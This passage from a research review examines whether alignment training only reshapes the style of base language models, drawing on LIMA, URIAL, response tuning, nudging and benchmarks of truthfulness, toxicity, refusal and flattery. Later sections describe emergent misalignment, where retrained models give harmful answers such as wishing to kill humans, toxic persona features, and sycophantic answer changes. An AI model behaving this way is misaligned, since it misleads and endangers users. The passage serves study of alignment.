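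The guarantee covers only what the rules describe. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in a field called "capital", "Sydney" is valid JSON but the wrong answer. A base model might also fill the field with "What is the capital of New Zealand?". The parser would accept this, even though the model has made the common mistake of continuing a list of questions instead of answering. A text field can also contain insults or dangerous instructions and still pass the check.

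Forcing tokens one at a time can also make poor choices more likely. For example, a model might start an object with field name A 90% of the time but finish it correctly in only 10% of those cases, and start with B 10% of the time and always finish correctly. Valid objects starting with A would then make up 9% of all outputs, and valid objects starting with B would make up 10%. If a developer discarded the invalid outputs, about 47% of the remaining ones would start with A. Constrained decoding would allow both names, choose A 90% of the time and force the model through a continuation that it would seldom have completed correctly by itself. Pyatkin and colleagues also cite research in which models reasoned less well when they had to keep to a format.

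Many real formats include rules that a basic JSON check does not cover. Skripko (2025) tests such rules in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*. In function calling, a model uses structured output to operate other software, such as a booking system. Each of the 750 test cases describes a function whose inputs include text, and the description contains a rule for that text, such as a ban on punctuation. A decoder that enforced only the data types would accept a sentence with a full stop, because the sentence is still a valid text value.

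None of the models Skripko tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored above 80%. When the text itself had to be valid JSON, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 58% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 68%. Skripko excluded the easiest rules, such as writing everything in capitals, and tasks that models always got right, so the failure rates overstate how often these models break format rules in ordinary use.

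## How little it takes to make a base model answer like an assistant

In 2021, Askell and colleagues made a base model act as an assistant without training it for the role. They put sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, and the model continued in the same style. This method is called in-context alignment because the instructions and examples go in the prompt and the weights stay unchanged. Lin and colleagues mention a later prompt of this kind, by Bai and colleagues (2022), with 14 examples and about 7,000 tokens. Researchers have since looked for smaller changes with the same effect. Smaller changes save computation, and the size of the smallest one that works is a clue to what the base model lacked.

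### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the central claim of this research, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In the mixture formula, alignment training would mainly change P(d | x), the probability of each kind of document.

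If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

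Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five aligned models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative, because it started from the same base model as LIMA. It was trained on 52,000 examples, yet the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. The quality of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

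Zhou and colleagues did not include LLaMA 65B in the comparison, so their study does not measure how much the 1,000 examples improved the model. The study is also only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because the examples total about 750,000 tokens and could have taught the model more than format.

### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by checking where a base model and its aligned version would write different things. They had the aligned model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, answer a question, always taking its most probable token. Then, for each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point and recorded how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

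Across 1,000 examples, the aligned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% of positions shifted. Most shifted tokens were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words of caution and refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried information seldom shifted. In one sample answer, "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were also the base model's first choices. The results were similar for two other pairs of models whose aligned versions had only supervised fine-tuning.

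The two models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue fluently. This fits the idea that the base model already contains the answer and that supplying the opening words is enough to produce it.

But the method also makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is. At every position after the first, the base model is continuing an answer that the aligned model began, so it never has to start one itself. The two models differ most in the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a text becomes an answer or another question.

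Counting tokens also gives them all equal weight. If one response to a request for bomb-making instructions begins "I can" and another begins "I cannot", they differ at one position, but everything that follows depends on it. Alignment training can therefore shift a small share of tokens and still make a large difference to safety. Even at 77.7% agreement, the base model would have preferred a different token about 45 times in a 200-token answer, which is not negligible.

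### Three examples and a description

Lin and colleagues next tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a short prompt of 1,011 tokens, which they call URIAL. It opens with a description of a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant that may refuse to discuss controversial topics. Three example questions with answers follow, on types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, list points where appropriate and end with a summary. In the answer about torture, the assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

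To test it, Lin and colleagues put together 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the responses to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the harmful ones for safety. The "template only" rows below are the closest to an unprompted base model, although those prompts still used a simple layout to mark where the request ended and the response began.

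| Model | Added to the request | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | Examples similar to the request | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Standard system prompt | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | Template only | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
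| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, one example | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, three examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | Standard system prompt | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

With three examples in its prompt, the base Llama-2-70B scored higher than its aligned version on helpfulness and almost as high on safety. Mistral 7B with the same prompt beat Mistral's instruction-tuned model on every quality. Using a different set of three examples changed Mistral's average score only from 4.63 to 4.64.

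Helpfulness and safety responded differently to the other changes. With only the template, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raised helpfulness from 3.05 to 3.70, but safety went from 1.57 to 1.50. A larger model predicts text better, but the text most likely to follow a harmful request may not be a refusal. Examples that resembled each request showed the smaller model the format of an answer and raised its helpfulness by almost a full point, but they did not make it decline harmful requests, and its safety score was still only 2.17.

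The description of the assistant seems to account for much of the larger model's safety. With the renewable energy example alone, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety, although its prompt contained no sample refusal. The model could evidently write safe responses once the prompt made clear that they were wanted. The smaller model needed eight examples to reach a safety score of 4.97, and its helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.08.

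### Training without instructions

A prompt with three good answers still shows the model what a good answer looks like. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether base models could follow instructions after changes that should not have taught them how.

In their first experiment, response tuning, they fine-tuned base models on the answers from LIMA without the requests. The models could learn what assistants' answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. A language model then compared each model's responses to new requests with those of an instruction-tuned version, trained on the same answers with the requests. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

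Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of these comparisons before any tuning and 43.3% after response tuning. OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining text, went from 4.7% to 43.7%. The Llama base model trailed its opponent by 3.7 points and the response-tuned model by 0.3, using the same formula as for InstructGPT's ratings above. But the opponent was a small model with about a thousand training examples, so matching it is much easier than matching a commercial assistant.

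Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training text might still have revealed the missing requests. Some answers begin by repeating the question, but fewer than 10% of LIMA's do, and removing these repetitions hardly changed the result for OLMo. The template also labelled the two speakers as user and assistant, which might have hinted at their roles. With the meaningless labels A and B instead, Llama's win rate was still 41.8%.

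#### Ranking answers and writing them

Response tuning could work only if the base model had already learned to match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with a property they call the response ranking capability. A model has it for a given pair of requests if

P(right answer | request) > P(other answer | request)

where the other answer is a good response to a different request. Choosing at random would satisfy this 50% of the time. The Llama base model satisfied it 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning on instructions had not improved the matching at all.

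A model can rank answers well and still respond badly if text that isn't an answer is more probable than any answer. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe. The base model might give the right recipe a probability of one in a million, a good answer to some other request one in a billion, and the line "Give me a recipe for cake" one in a hundred. The right recipe is then 1,000 times as likely as the wrong answer, but the line about cake is 10,000 times as likely as the right recipe.

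If training then makes all answer-like text 100,000 times as probable, the tiramisu recipe becomes ten times as likely as the line about cake. It also remains more likely than the wrong answer, although the training taught the model nothing about tiramisu. These invented numbers illustrate how response tuning could succeed. The ranking test may even understate the base model's ability. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so a short irrelevant answer can outrank a long correct one.

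#### Poems, recipes and chess

Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on a single kind of task, so that even the style of the training answers would be wrong for most requests. They used five datasets, each with between 374 and 1,000 examples.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
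| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only on mathematics problems could explain how the American states got their names. It answered most requests in ordinary prose but often ended with four hash marks and a number, which is how the mathematics examples marked their final answers. When a request resembled its training problems, it wrote a mathematical derivation.

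Fine-tuning on lists of chess moves did not help, because the models then responded to almost any request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, so the models learned to assign very high probability to starting any response that way. The failure serves as a control, showing that fine-tuning in the same template does not by itself produce the improvement.

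#### Three rules

In the last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left the base model's weights alone and changed its probabilities with three rules that they wrote by hand:

- make the stop token more likely as the response gets longer
- raise or lower the probabilities of 15 chosen tokens by fixed amounts, for instance making "I", "should" and the angle bracket less likely
- make every token that has already appeared in the response less likely to appear again

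The rules give each token *w* a score, which becomes a probability P_rules. The software multiplies this by the base model's own probability and rescales:

P(w | x) = P_base(w | x) × P_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of 4 raises a token's probability by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, relative to a token with a score of 0.

These rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. They contain no information about any request, so whatever was right in the answers must have come from the base model. Without the rule about stopping, the win rate fell to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens. The base model's responses were poor in large part because they went on too long.

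The rules were simple but may not have been easy to find, because the researchers adjusted them by trial and error on a separate set of requests. The answers were also far from excellent. Hewitt and colleagues print three that they did not hand-pick, and they consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### Judges that reward style and tasks that do not

Language models judged most of these comparisons, and they may favour a response because it sounds like an assistant. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. When GPT-4o judged their responses to new mathematics problems, the LIMA-trained model won more often, even though many of its answers were wrong.

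Lin and colleagues' scores are open to the same doubt, because they modelled their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and then used those models as judges. People who checked some of the comparisons agreed with the model judges 87.8% of the time, but style can sway people too. A preference for long answers, however, cannot explain why URIAL beat Llama-2-70B Chat, because URIAL's responses averaged 171 words and the chat model's averaged 258.

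Style could also have inflated the response-tuned model's win rate of 43.3%. The model and its opponent had learned from the same answers, so a judge who looked only at style would rate them about equal even if the response-tuned model's content was worse. The win rate is therefore better evidence that the model learned the style of those answers than that its own answers were nearly as good as its opponent's.

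Tasks with a known correct answer avoid much of this problem. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, used them to test a method in which a small aligned model helps a large base model. The base model writes the response until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, such as 40%. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The researchers used low probability as the signal because base models were least certain where their predictions differed from those of their aligned versions. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens and determined when the response ended.

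On the school math problems of GSM8K, the base model Llama-2-70B scored 10.0% alone, and the much smaller Llama-2-7B Chat, its helper, scored 25.5% alone. Together they scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70B Chat. On a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of words, a large Gemma 2 base model scored 6.7%, a small aligned one scored 4.7%, and the two together scored 86.0%. The pair must have used an ability that neither model showed alone, and that ability more likely came from the large model.

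Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as its answer, so some of the gain on GSM8K may come from clearer endings. But their examples also show a change in the reasoning. On one problem, the base model alone answered directly and got it wrong. When the small model supplied "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the right answer.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, used single-word nudges to study how alignment narrows a model's range of outputs. Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model, Llama 3 70B, was unsure. Because the Instruct model is much weaker, any improvement is unlikely to come from its knowledge. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), the paper behind this part of Yang's dissertation, concludes that alignment training may narrow the range by steering a model towards a few stylistic words, such as "Sure". It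 does not determine which stage of training does this.

Nudging changes the text only slightly, but a trained network with billions of parameters chooses the new words. Nudging supports the view that large base models have abilities they seldom show by default, but it doesn't show that little information is needed to bring them out.

Researchers agree less about harder reasoning. Lin and colleagues found that URIAL was weaker than OpenAI's models at mathematics and coding, but the aligned open models were too, so the prompt may not be the cause. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and aligned models is stylistic but argues that the difference in reasoning ability may be more than that.

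### Measuring the size of the change

A thousand examples, a prompt and a set of rules are hard to compare, and "superficial" has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure all such changes in bits. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with it:

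C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the score and θ is the model's weights, which the program can use but which don't count towards its length. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a correction to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

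No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many methods and kept the best program at each length. Their base models, mostly taken from before the last stages of pretraining, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K when given only the problem. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. The shortest useful programs were prompts, and longer ones with training data or weight corrections improved scores further.

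These results strongly support the hypothesis because 545 bytes cannot teach a model much mathematics. They also answer an objection from critics such as Chen and colleagues (2025), who argued that reasoning is not superficial because adjusting only a model's output layer did not improve it enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that such adjustments were longer and less effective than other programs, so the failure of these adjustments doesn't show that a large change is necessary.

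The definition still leaves open how short a program must be. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program the size of a single image file, and the longest programs did not do much better. It is unclear whether the remaining errors could be fixed with far more information or are beyond the model.

### Knowing something and using it in an answer

If the hypothesis is right, alignment training should also leave what a model represents about a text largely unchanged. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* by comparing the answers of six base models and their aligned versions with the output of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal state.

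One test asked models to judge whether negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", were true or false. The score measures sensitivity, where 0 means guessing, a negative score means the model tends to confuse true with false, and 4.54 is the maximum on this test. Probes reached the maximum for all six base models, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.80, and those of Apertus, an open model, scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's answers scored 3.36 and Apertus's scored 4.54. Both models had contained the information before fine-tuning, but little or none of it was properly used in their answers.

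Fine-tuning did not always help. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the negated statements perfectly, and fine-tuning made OLMo 3 slightly worse. When the task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the aligned model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved many of the models, but the aligned models still did worse than the base models.

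Laubrock also copied internal states from one version of a model into the other to find where fine-tuning had changed it. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the states at the statement's own words, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model processed the statement itself. In Apertus, the same copy transferred at most 23%, and most of the change appeared at the words after the statement. The change was superficial in that it added little knowledge, but in both models it began well before the final layers, so it was not just a late adjustment to style.

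### Which gaps are failures of selection

A gap is a failure of selection if the base model can already produce the right kind of response and a change that doesn't teach it the task makes it usually do so. Failing to answer a request instead of continuing it, and failing to stop after the answer, are both gaps of this kind. Three rules that don't depend on the request greatly improved both behaviors, and response tuning improved them more. Gaps in tone and layout also qualify, since a short prompt was enough to change them. The evidence comes mainly from small and medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024. Some of these models may have seen assistant-style text in pretraining, but OLMo's results make it unlikely that this explains all of the evidence.

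Getting a base model to follow precise constraints seems to take much more information than getting it to answer like an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured task complexity on IFEval, where Olmo 3 7B reached its best score, 68.5%, only with a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. With 100,000 bits, far more than a short prompt takes up, the base models were still well below their best. A shorter program might exist that nobody has found, and 3 megabytes is still tiny compared with the pretraining data. But nothing so far shows that a base model can follow many exact constraints once it understands that it should answer. Part of the 68.5% is also weak evidence of instruction following, because the same network could reach 26.6% with random weights in place of pretrained ones.

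After alignment training, by contrast, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to IFEval or GSM8K scores, because the models already did well without the extra information. Their training had included practice material for both tests, so familiarity with the tests may partly explain this.

The gains from 545 bytes and from nudging show that base models often fail to use mathematical reasoning they are capable of. But aligned models still scored higher than any program could get from the base versions that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested. On GSM8K, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4% as a base model and 82.8% after alignment. This remaining gap may reflect new ability.

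Similarly, getting a model to refuse openly harmful requests is easier than getting it to refuse reliably. The jump in Llama-2-70B's score from 1.50 to 4.88 is good evidence that it could already refuse openly harmful requests, and that it didn't by default because nothing in the prompt called for a refusal. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the assistant declined all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

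Half of Lin and colleagues' harmful requests came from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. In that earlier study, attackers could change their approach from one turn to the next, and a prompt full of sample conversations gave little protection. The two studies used different prompts and models, so their results do not contradict each other. But a high score on 200 fixed requests shows only that a prompt can bring out refusals, and no experiment here shows that a prompt can keep a model refusing when someone keeps trying.

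## Tests of truthfulness, toxicity, refusal and flattery

Evidence that base models fall short of human values often comes from tests that each measure one kind of behavior, such as repeating a myth, insulting someone, helping with a crime or agreeing with a mistaken user. Most of these tests assume that the model will answer. A base model often writes something else, such as a list of further questions, and the scorer then has to decide whether that is honest or safe.

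### Truthfulness

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. One question is what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, and the true answer is that the seeds pass through the digestive system. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This fits the argument from the pretraining loss, since a model that predicts web text better also predicts the myths in it better. InstructGPT later gave nearly twice as many true and informative answers as GPT-3.

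Newer results are less clear-cut and suggest that learning to follow instructions doesn't always make a model's answers truer. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Llama-8B without fine-tuning gave true and informative answers to 33.5% of the questions. The researchers fine-tuned four models on instructions they had deliberately damaged, for instance by removing common words or shuffling the word order. Three of the four scored higher when all the training instructions were damaged, but Qwen-7B did best with no fine-tuning.

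In a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model picks a lettered option, so no one has to grade written answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used this version to test 13 open models from five families. Each family included a base model and at least one aligned version. Alignment training changed accuracy by up to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but by a few points on three other sets of questions.

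Alignment training had a larger effect on confidence. Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between a model's chosen answer and the runner-up, and found that alignment training multiplied it by about 2 to 20. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy. The aligned models therefore did poorly by Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty, which requires confidence to match accuracy.

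TruthfulQA's main weakness is that a model can raise its truth score by saying less, as GPT-3 did. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a recent base model may have seen them and their answers in pretraining.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal states instead of its answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this mainly with base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", and computed

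v = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

Here h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, written as a list of numbers, and v is the truth direction. If the state for a new statement lies far along v, the model represents the statement as true. The truth directions of the base and aligned models were very similar, and a direction taken from one version could change how the other classified statements as true or false.

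Du and colleagues also looked for the places where a network stores facts. They gave the model a false statement, replaced one part of its internal state with the matching part from a true statement, and checked whether its judgement moved towards "true". This worked in almost the same places in the base and aligned versions of Llama, with correlations of at least 0.98 on seven sets of statements. Putting states from the base model into the aligned one nearly always worked too, but putting the aligned model's states into the base model often failed. Alignment training therefore seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

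These findings agree with those of Laubrock, whose probes separated true statements from false ones in every base model tested. A base model that repeats a myth may therefore contain the information needed to correct it. However, this evidence comes from facts that few people get wrong, such as which country New York is in. TruthfulQA covers subjects on which much of the web is wrong, and a model trained on that text may represent the myth as true.

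### Toxicity

In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings taken from web text. They had models write 25 continuations of each one and used the Perspective API to score them for toxicity. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless beginnings.

Measuring the worst of 25 outputs makes toxicity seem more common than it is in a single output. If each continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic, about half of all sets of 25 would contain at least one toxic continuation. The study also covered only base models, so it did not measure the effect of alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT and found them about equally toxic unless the prompt asked for respectful text.

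Recent scores on this test for both a base model and its aligned version are hard to find. Some researchers instead use ToxiGen, a collection of statements, many of them hateful, about minority groups. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* reports that Llama-8B without fine-tuning produced toxic text 85.4% of the time on ToxiGen. The model was less toxic after training on damaged instructions, but the larger Qwen-72B did better with intact ones.

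A figure of 85.4% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the result of such tests depends largely on the prompts. The most probable continuation of an offensive passage is usually more of the same, so a base model that predicts text well can score badly. An aligned model receives the same passage as a user message in its chat template, and it may reply or decline instead of continuing the passage. The gap between the two models' scores therefore reflects the change in format and task as well as any difference in how readily they write offensive text.

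### Refusal

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before alignment training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three base models harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. Llama 3 8B refused 48.0% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35.2%, and Mistral 7B refused 15.6%.

An earlier blog post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, gives similar figures for another group of models. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. A model that refused at random would refuse both kinds equally often, so these base models were selective, but they refused harmful requests far less consistently than the chat versions did.

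Under the mixture formula, a base model refuses when the prompt resembles documents in which somebody refuses. Researchers usually present the request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and assistants often turn down harmful requests, as one reader notes in the comments on *base llms refuse too*. Another reader adds that a model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant".

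Chatbot transcripts are one likely source of the pattern. They have become common on the web since ChatGPT's release, and many contain refusals. According to the comments, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were not trained on unfiltered web text, so the choice of pretraining data may also have contributed.

LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also produced refusals, according to the comments, though one reader calls many of them "incompetent". People in novels and on forums also decline to help with crimes, so chatbot transcripts are probably not the only source of refusals.

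The prompt also strongly affects how often a base model refuses requests. One commenter gave a base model a short introduction describing an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The model then refused every harmful request, although the introduction mentioned neither harm nor refusal. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave Llama-2-70B their short prompt.

The main flaw in these rates is that a response can fail to refuse without helping. A simple scoring program checks whether a response opens with a common refusal phrase. It counts everything else as a failure to refuse, including a list of further questions, a repetition of the request or nonsense. It can also count a response as a refusal if the response opens with an apology but then gives the requested advice.

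Mistral's refusal rate of 15.6% therefore doesn't mean that it gave useful help the other 84% of the time. Yu and colleagues measured compliance separately, on a different collection of requests, HarmBench. Llama complied with 48.4% of those requests, Qwen with 32.7% and Mistral with 42.1%. Because the requests differed, the refusal and compliance rates can't simply be added. But if both collections were equally difficult, about 42% of Mistral's responses and 32% of Qwen's would have been neither a refusal nor help, compared with 4% of Llama's.

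A fair test would have people or another model sort the responses into refusals, usable help and everything else, and report the share of each.

### Whether narrow retraining restores the base model

If alignment training hides harmful tendencies in the base model, further training might expose them again. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning an aligned model on computer code with security flaws could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the harmful behaviour was already in the base model and returns as the extra training erodes the alignment training.

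Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and an aligned model that Betley and colleagues had retrained on insecure code. Giordani gave each version the same question and prewritten answer, then added up the log-probabilities that the version assigned to the answer's tokens. In one example, a user offers the model a wish, and in the prewritten answer the model wishes to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base and retrained models assigned this answer similar probabilities, while the aligned model assigned it a much lower one.

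The models' predictions after the words "I wish I could" followed the same pattern. The aligned model strongly favoured "help", while the base and retrained models spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase". Giordani also found that the retrained model's internal states resembled the aligned model's in the early layers but became more like the base model's in the later ones.

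The same measurements on harmless text weaken the argument. The table gives average log-probabilities for some of the collections Giordani tested. A number closer to zero means the model assigned the text a higher probability. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the texts differ in length.

| Text | Base | Aligned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers from TruthfulQA | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
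| Answers to everyday requests | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Compliant answers to harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Subtly offensive answers | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |

The aligned model gave every kind of text a lower probability than the other models did, including true answers about watermelon seeds. Its low probability for harmful answers is therefore poor evidence that it disfavours harm in particular. A simpler explanation is that alignment training concentrates a model's probability on its own style of answer, which makes text from other sources less likely. Giordani acknowledges that the results for harmful and harmless collections do not differ significantly.

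The retrained model's figures also differed from the base model's. It gave a higher probability than the base model to the text in eight of Giordani's nine collections. In all nine, its uncertainty about the next token was between the base model's and the aligned model's.

A better test would compare a harmful answer with a decent answer to the same question:

log P(harmful | x) − log P(decent | x)

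If a model assigned both answers a low probability because of their style, much of that effect would cancel out. Giordani's data included refusals of the same harmful requests, but the published probabilities do not cover them.

The rival explanation is that retraining strengthens a malicious character that the model learned from its pretraining text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that can make a model's answers more or less misaligned. It also reports emergent misalignment in models that never had safety training. This is a serious problem for the reversion claim, because those models had none to lose.

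*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also supports this reading with results from an aligned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The misalignment depended on a small set of internal patterns that were present before retraining. When the researchers blocked these patterns during retraining, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been retrained, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%.

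Both readings may be partly right. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that retraining four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, as one would expect if alignment were wearing away.

A single malicious character does not fully explain why models retrained on harmful data give harmful answers. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, retrained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while still identifying themselves as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that retraining may also damage a model's ability to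 keep different characters apart.

If retraining restores the base model, the base model should give harmful answers to ordinary questions about as often as the retrained one. If retraining instead selects a malicious character, the base model should seldom give such answers without a cue, because that character is only one of many it contains. Giordani measured the probability each model assigned to answers supplied by someone else. A more direct test would be to sample many answers from the base model and count how many of the coherent ones are harmful.

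### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than answer accurately. Several tests suggest that alignment training makes it worse.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of base and aligned models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had chosen a wrong option. They counted a changed answer only if the model was right without the cue and chose the cue's wrong option with it.

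For four of the five base models, the number of question pairs with changed answers was only 0.2% to 3.9% of the number for their aligned versions. However, the base models had far fewer pairs that could be counted. The table shows changed answers as a share of all changed and kept answers.

| Model | Base: changed | Base: kept | Base: share changed | Aligned: changed | Aligned: kept | Aligned: share changed |
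|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 | 6,733 | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 | 11,236 | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 | 5,664 | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 | 3,900 | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 54.4% | 3,677 | 11,906 | 23.6% |

On this measure, the Mistral base model changed its answers about 13% as often as the aligned version, rather than 1.7% as often. The difference is still large, but the comparison may make the base models look more resistant to the cue than they are. It leaves out questions that a model got wrong without the cue, and base models rarely gave a readable letter when the cue was a misleading argument. The remaining questions may be the ones on which the base models were most confident.

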